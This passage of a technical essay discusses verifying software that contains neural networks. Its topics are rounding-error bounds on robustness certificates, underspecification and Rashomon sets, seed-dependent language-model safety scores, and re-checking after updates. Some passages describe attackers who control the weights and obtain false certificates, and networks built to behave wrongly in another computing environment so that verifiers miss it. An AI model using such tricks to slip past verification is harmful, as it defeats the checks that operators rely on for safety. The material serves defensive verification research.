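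One response is to verify the code itself. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 verification tasks with neural-network code, ranging from single functions to complete networks. On average, a verifier answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. The most productive verifier, CBMC, gave 371 correct answers and 121 incorrect ones, all false alarms. PeSCo made the more dangerous error of calling unsafe code safe on ten tasks. The average success rate was 42% for single layers but only 3% for a set of networks trained for control tasks. The study used 2024 versions of the tools, and later versions have improved moderately.

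#### Adding a bound on the rounding error

Another response is to keep the proof over the real numbers and add a bound on the rounding error, as Murray (2026) does for image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The usual method uses the margin m by which the winning class beats another class, and a constant L that limits how fast this margin can change as the input changes. If m > Lε for every other class, no input within a distance ε of the original can change the result.

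In rounded arithmetic, however, no such L exists, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the L of the mathematical network and requires:

m > Lε + r

Here r bounds the effect of rounding on the margin over the whole region around the input. Suppose m = 0.7, L = 2 and ε = 0.3. The old check succeeds because 0.7 is greater than Lε = 0.6. The new check succeeds if r is 0.05 but fails if r is 0.2.

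The same correction applies to the earlier argument that two runs of the estimator can cover all distances from 15 m to 20 m. One run gave h(17) = 26, which left 4 m to spare. With L = 2, that was just enough to cover the 2 m down to 15 m. If rounding can change both the observed estimate and the estimate at an untested distance by up to ρ metres, the run covers only (4 − 2ρ)/2 = 2 − ρ metres on each side, which leaves a gap of ρ metres just above 15 m.

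Murray first tested whether the old method fails in practice. For ordinary trained networks, a search found false certificates only when ε was around a millionth or less, and none among the certified test images at the values people normally use. But an attacker who controlled the weights could obtain false certificates for some ordinary images while hardly changing the network's accuracy. The old method cannot distinguish these networks from harmless ones because it never examines the rounding error.

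The new check certifies fewer inputs. Measuring the rounding error on a 64-bit run of the network before it goes into use recovers part of the loss:

| Data | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, 32-bit arithmetic | Certified, 32-bit with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
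| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python code without a correctness proof.

#### When the order of additions varies

Murray's bound assumes standard arithmetic, and the computer may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The order makes no difference over the real numbers, but it can change the result in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

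In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed how much N and N̂ can differ by building networks that behave normally in one computing environment and wrongly in another. One classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another's accuracy fell by the same amount when the same graphics processor handled one image at a time instead of ten. When they tested eight well-known verifiers on four such networks, every verifier missed the wrong behaviour in at least two.

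These results show that knowing a network's weights is not enough to determine its behaviour. The networks were constructed deliberately, so the results do not show that ordinary networks fail this way. If the order of additions can vary, one input can have several possible outputs, and Szász and colleagues require the property to hold for all of them. This is the universal reading again, applied to a network with fixed weights.

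It also gives a practical reason to write a contract for a known network. Suppose estimates can be any real numbers and N(20) is exactly 30. A car running N brakes, but N̂ might return 30.000002, the next 32-bit number, and then the real car doesn't brake. A contract can allow for this difference. If N is always within 9.9 m of the true distance and rounding changes each estimate by at most 0.1 m, then N̂ is within 10 m, and the universal program proof covers it as another allowed estimator.

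### Networks with equal scores

The engineer may have to verify the program before training is complete, or may plan to retrain the network regularly. In either case, the specification can at best describe what training produces, usually by a test score.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how little a test score determines. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on data like the training data. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had already learned from about 300 million images. All the copies then classified distorted or unusual pictures. The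 table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (1.3) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

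The ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones. Scores on standard images were a poor guide to which copies would do well on the distorted images, so an engineer could not have used them to pick the better copies. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of the standard images and 51% of the images with unusual settings.

Medical models had the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them gave almost identical confidence scores on pictures from four types of camera in the training data, but markedly different scores on pictures from a fifth type that was not. A program that refers patients above a certain confidence level would therefore make different decisions about some patients depending on the seed.

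These models are old, but recent work has found similar variation. Researchers now often call a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set as every model of a given type whose test error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's error. Models in the set can still disagree about individual cases. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) extends the finding to forecasts, where equally accurate models can predict different courses of events.

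*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning of language models with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, although random sampling of the replies may account for part of this difference. Fixing the seed may not be enough to reproduce a model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training runs with identical seeds diverged because some numerical routines gave varying results.

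Even a finished language model does not have one fixed behaviour. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent models the same requests repeatedly and recorded whether they refused. Their decisions flipped at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1, a setting with considerable randomness, and 7.8% at temperature 0, which is meant to remove the randomness.

#### A test score as a specification

Suppose the specification of h is "the estimate is within 10 m of the true distance for at least 100 of the 101 distances". A table that has h(20) = 35 and is correct everywhere else meets this specification with a score of 99%, but it leaves the brakes off at 20 m. The program therefore fails under the universal reading. It still passes under the existential one, because the table h(d) = d also meets the specification. For a camera-based estimator, a test score is an even weaker specification, because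 it doesn't restrict the estimates for images outside the test set.

Checking every member of a Rashomon set separately is rarely feasible. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes listing the whole set as generally intractable, but it also describes methods that search the set for a model with a desired property, such as less discrimination. This existential search is useful because the builder can install the model it finds.

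Other work tries to reduce the disagreement between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses one approach, which adjusts models where their predictions differ most. But agreement cannot replace a contract, because two estimators that both output 35 m when the true distance is 20 m agree and are both unsafe.

### Verification after an update

A system that receives updates runs a series of networks N₁, N₂, N₃, …, and it is safe throughout only if Safe(Nₖ) holds for every k. A joint analysis of the program and N₁ covers only the case k = 1.

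Repeating the joint analysis takes hours even for small networks. With DeepSymbol, Christakis and colleagues needed 1 hour 21 minutes, 3 hours 53 minutes and 2 hours 58 minutes for the three maps on a 48-core computer. The network analysis took only 16% to 30% of this time, but the engineer cannot reuse the rest of the analysis, because Crab's results depend on the outputs it received from the old network. With a contract, the program proof remains valid and only the component check has to run again.

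Some component checks can be repeated quickly after retraining. Murray's certifier needs 5.5 seconds of preparation for the digit network and about 2 milliseconds per image, so it could recertify all 10,000 test images in about 25 seconds on a laptop. By the same calculation, the largest physics network and its 500,000 test records would take about 37 minutes. These certificates cover small regions around individual inputs, so they do not establish a contract for all inputs.

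Compression also changes the network, either by removing connections (pruning) or by storing the numbers with fewer bits (quantisation). Murray mentions differential verification, which bounds the difference between the outputs of a network and its compressed version. This can make an old proof reusable. If the original estimator errs by at most 8 m and compression changes each estimate by at most 1.5 m, the compressed estimator errs by at most 9.5 m and still meets the 10 m contract. The remaining 0.5 m also has to cover rounding, because existing methods of this kind assume exact arithmetic for both networks. If the original estimator's error could reach the full 10 m, the old proof would leave no room for compression.

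Using fewer bits can invalidate every certificate. Murray's check lost nothing with 64-bit numbers and usually little with 32-bit numbers, but it certified no inputs with 16-bit numbers. It failed because the bound on the rounding error had become too large, which does not mean that the 16-bit networks are unsafe.

Sometimes an operator replaces a network on purpose. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that an institution under attack could switch to an equally accurate model that fails on different inputs. If the institution has five candidate models, the specification can be "h is one of these five", and the universal reading requires checking all five in advance.

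The paper also suggests rotating between models so that one attack does not work on all of them. This can break a program that is safe with each model alone, such as the earlier one whose two decisions must agree. If the first call goes to a network that returns 30 and the second to one that returns 31, the car brakes without cutting the engine power. The verifier therefore has to allow for each call returning a different value.

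A supplier that offers a model only through an interface can also replace it without telling the customer, who has no weights or model file to check for changes. Repeating a set of tests may reveal a change, but models with the same scores can behave differently, as the ResNet-50 copies did. The customer's proof therefore has to rely on a runtime monitor and assume nothing about the model.

### Who decides how the component behaves

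Cerrito and colleagues distinguished the existential and universal readings by who or what completes the model. For a learned component, this can be its builder, the training process, a supplier or an attacker.

The existential reading is easiest to defend when a builder trains several networks and installs one of them. A "yes" means that a safe network is possible, so the builder can look for one, check it and keep it. The check of that particular network, in the form in which it will run, is what justifies installing it. That justification fails if the builder later retrains the network, compresses it or moves it to other hardware without repeating the check.

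The universal reading assumes the worst case for the random outcome of training. A probability might describe that outcome better and less pessimistically, but it leaves a risk that the engineer doesn't need to accept when they can check each new network separately. For example, if the engineer trains 50 networks with different seeds and all of them pass the component check, at most about 5.8% of networks from the same process would fail it, with 95% confidence. That bound still allows about one bad network in 17, and it no longer applies once the data or the settings change.

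But the universal reading is of little use here if the specification is only a test score, because almost any program will fail verification. It becomes useful once the component has a contract tight enough to prove the program safe. Differences between seeds then affect only whether a given network passes the component check.

A customer who buys a component from a supplier can use the existential reading before ordering. After delivery, the customer needs the universal reading together with a component check or a monitor. The supplier's promise that an update meets the contract can replace the check only if the customer has reason to trust that promise.

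The strongest reason for the universal reading is that an attacker may pick any unsafe behaviour the specification allows. The argument fails if the specification leaves out something the attacker can influence. A proof about every real-valued estimator within 10 m does not cover software whose rounding errors take it outside that bound. Szász and colleagues present networks that exploit this kind of gap. They expect that verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the computer running the network, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation. If the number format, rounding rules and order of operations are all fixed, a verifier that follows the same steps can give a valid bound. The operator then has to ensure that the network runs only in that environment.
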